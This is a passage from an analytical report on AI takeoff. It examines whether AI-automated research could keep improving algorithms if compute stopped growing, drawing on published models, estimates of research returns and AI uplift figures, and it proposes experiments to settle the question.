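### Why it might continue

Better methods also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. Sceptics reply that the frontier advances as well, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

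Forethought answers that, if this reply were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that the number of such experiments doesn't strictly limit progress, but weaker evidence that progress would continue if compute stopped growing, because total compute grew rapidly the whole time.

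Researchers also differ greatly in how well they choose experiments. The AI Futures Project calls this skill "research taste", which includes setting directions and drawing the right lessons from results. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one. Though the sample is small, this guess suggests that better choices could replace a lot of compute.

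In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the fastest scenarios usually depend on better research taste, which makes each experiment more valuable. Faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for the experiments its coders set up. Suppose a doubling of software efficiency makes an AI's experiments 1.5 times as valuable, while the next doubling takes 1.3 times as much research effort. The next doubling then arrives about 13% sooner. With the two numbers swapped, it arrives about 15% later. The project's simulations include both outcomes, ranging from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades until more compute arrives.

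A compute shortage would also change which methods researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected their compute to keep growing. They had little reason to search for methods that get the most from a fixed number of chips. Lifland of the AI Futures Project similarly expects laboratories with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. DeepSeek's cheap training run on restricted chips fits this view, but one example can't show how long such savings would last.

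Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. It thinks a shortage of compute probably won't limit the early stages of such growth much, but could stop it later.

### What OpenAI's growth implies for a freeze

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compare the growth of OpenAI's research inputs since late 2022 with the growth of software efficiency. Compute grew 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, or 1.3 and 0.85 as logarithmic rates. They give compute about two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and assume that software efficiency triples every year. The return to research is then

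$$r = \frac{1.1}{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1.3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

Efficiency grew at almost the same rate as the inputs that produced it. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, we can use the same numbers to calculate how fast efficiency would eventually grow with compute frozen.

| Research labour after the freeze | Eventual growth in software efficiency per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
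|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Slows towards zero | Longer each time |
| Grows 2.3× a year | 1.3× | 8.5 years |
| Grows 10× a year | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Grows 32× a year | 3× | 2.1 years |

If staff kept growing at the recent rate, a compute freeze would slow algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year. The slowdown would again be gradual. If doubling research inputs doubles the speed of research, the slowdown would be about half complete after nine months. To keep tripling efficiency each year without more compute, the company would need research labour to grow more than thirtyfold a year.

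AI could supply that growth for a while, and better methods would let the same chips run more AI researchers. But with a weight of one third on labour, this feedback loop dies out. If methods become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, which eventually raises efficiency by another 25%. The extra researchers this allows add 7%, and the next round adds 2%. The loop sustains itself only if each round adds at least as much as the one before, which requires a return above 1.

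Whether it does depends on two disputed points. The table gives the return under four combinations of assumptions.

| Growth in software efficiency before the freeze | Better methods don't provide more useful experiments | Better methods provide more useful experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 10× a year | 0.67 | 2.0 |

Only the last combination clearly exceeds 1. If algorithmic progress is threefold and Forethought is right about experiments, the result is too close to 1 to tell whether it is above or below. Ho and Whitfill also estimated the return by counting published papers, and their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were all above 1. But those estimates don't account for fixed compute, and paper counts miss ideas borrowed from other fields.

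Compute might not stay fixed for long, because AI could also help design chips and raise the money to buy them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors. Growth became explosive within six years. A war or a legal limit that held compute down would block much of the feedback through chips and funding.

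### Whether AI already speeds itself up enough

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how useful AI must be to researchers for progress to keep accelerating without growth in compute or staff. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and rises by about 4.5 points when effective compute doubles. If research effort and software efficiency grow at the same rate, the feedback loop between better AI and faster research sustains itself only if each 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

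Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift, and 9% per point compounded over 16 points is about fourfold.

That estimate relies on self-reports that Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. It also covers uplift for engineers, not for research as a whole. If labour has a third of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only about 3% per point.

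The threshold is also uncertain, and falls to about 7% if algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. The benefit per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold uplift came from the last eight points, the benefit would be about 19% per point for engineers, or 6% for research with the same weight on labour. On these numbers the loop probably didn't sustain itself, but two of the people who made the calculation write in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

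*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a feedback loop can start to amplify itself before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be rapid without such amplification, so we can't tell from speed alone whether a loop is amplifying itself.

Cunningham and colleagues collect other measures that the laboratories have published, all self-reported. Anthropic says each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. According to the laboratories' reports on their models, AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but often fails at complex debugging.

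OpenAI says the share of its research compute that runs coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. This is strong evidence that its researchers find the agents useful. But a company whose compute had stopped growing would have to choose between more agents and more experiments.

### A simpler model and its assumption about compute

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published one with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its equation for software efficiency *S* is

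$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

*L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each of the others. As before, *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows and never quite reaches 100%.

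The median forecast is that AI automates 99% of AI research and development in 2032. Kwa varied the parameters one at a time and found that *β* and the effective compute needed to automate more of the work matter most. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and going from 50% to 99% takes between a thousand and 240 million times as much.

The relative weight of labour and compute hardly changed the date in Kwa's simulations. Compute grows in every simulation, by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Labour also grows quickly, through automation, so it makes little difference which of the two is weighted more heavily. The result therefore doesn't show that the dispute about substitution is unimportant.

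In a compute freeze, the relative weights on compute and labour would matter a great deal. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges, compute accounts for about 82% of the growth in research inputs before automation adds anything. Going from 50% to 99% automation makes labour on the remaining tasks 50 times as plentiful but research only 2.3 times as fast, which is the same effect as about 15 months of compute growth. The model uses deliberately conservative assumptions about automation and leaves out research taste, so it may understate what AI researchers could do without new chips.

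Kwa thinks any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless somebody deliberately slows AI or progress stalls. He says progress could stall, for example, if growth in compute and staff slowed around 2030, nobody found a better architecture, and laboratories found nothing new worth scaling up. The first condition, slower growth in compute and staff, is the kind of shock this report examines.

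### An experiment that could tell the views apart

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve their methods. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour, and suggest using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for people. Trammell would give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it.

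Combining these designs would test the main disagreements together. Suppose one group of agents gets a standard amount of compute for experiments, and another group has a hundred times as many agents but the same total compute. Under the earlier formula, the larger group would work about twice as fast if the elasticity is 0.5, ten times as fast if it is 1, and 30 times as fast if it is 2. These differences are large enough to measure even if the results are noisy.

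A third group would have a hundred times as many agents and a hundred times as much compute. If it makes far more progress than the group with extra agents alone, a lack of compute was limiting that group. If it does little better, the agents are probably duplicating work or waiting for one another, as Trammell expects. The experimenters would have to compare progress from the same starting point, because later improvements are harder to find.

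The last step would be to try the winning methods on much larger models. If the gains shrink or disappear, small experiments can't replace large ones. If the gains carry over, AI researchers could make real progress with a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill point out that a test at the frontier needs enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could run it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper option: surveying research managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses about small changes, and the formula's predictions for a doubling of labour range only from 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold.
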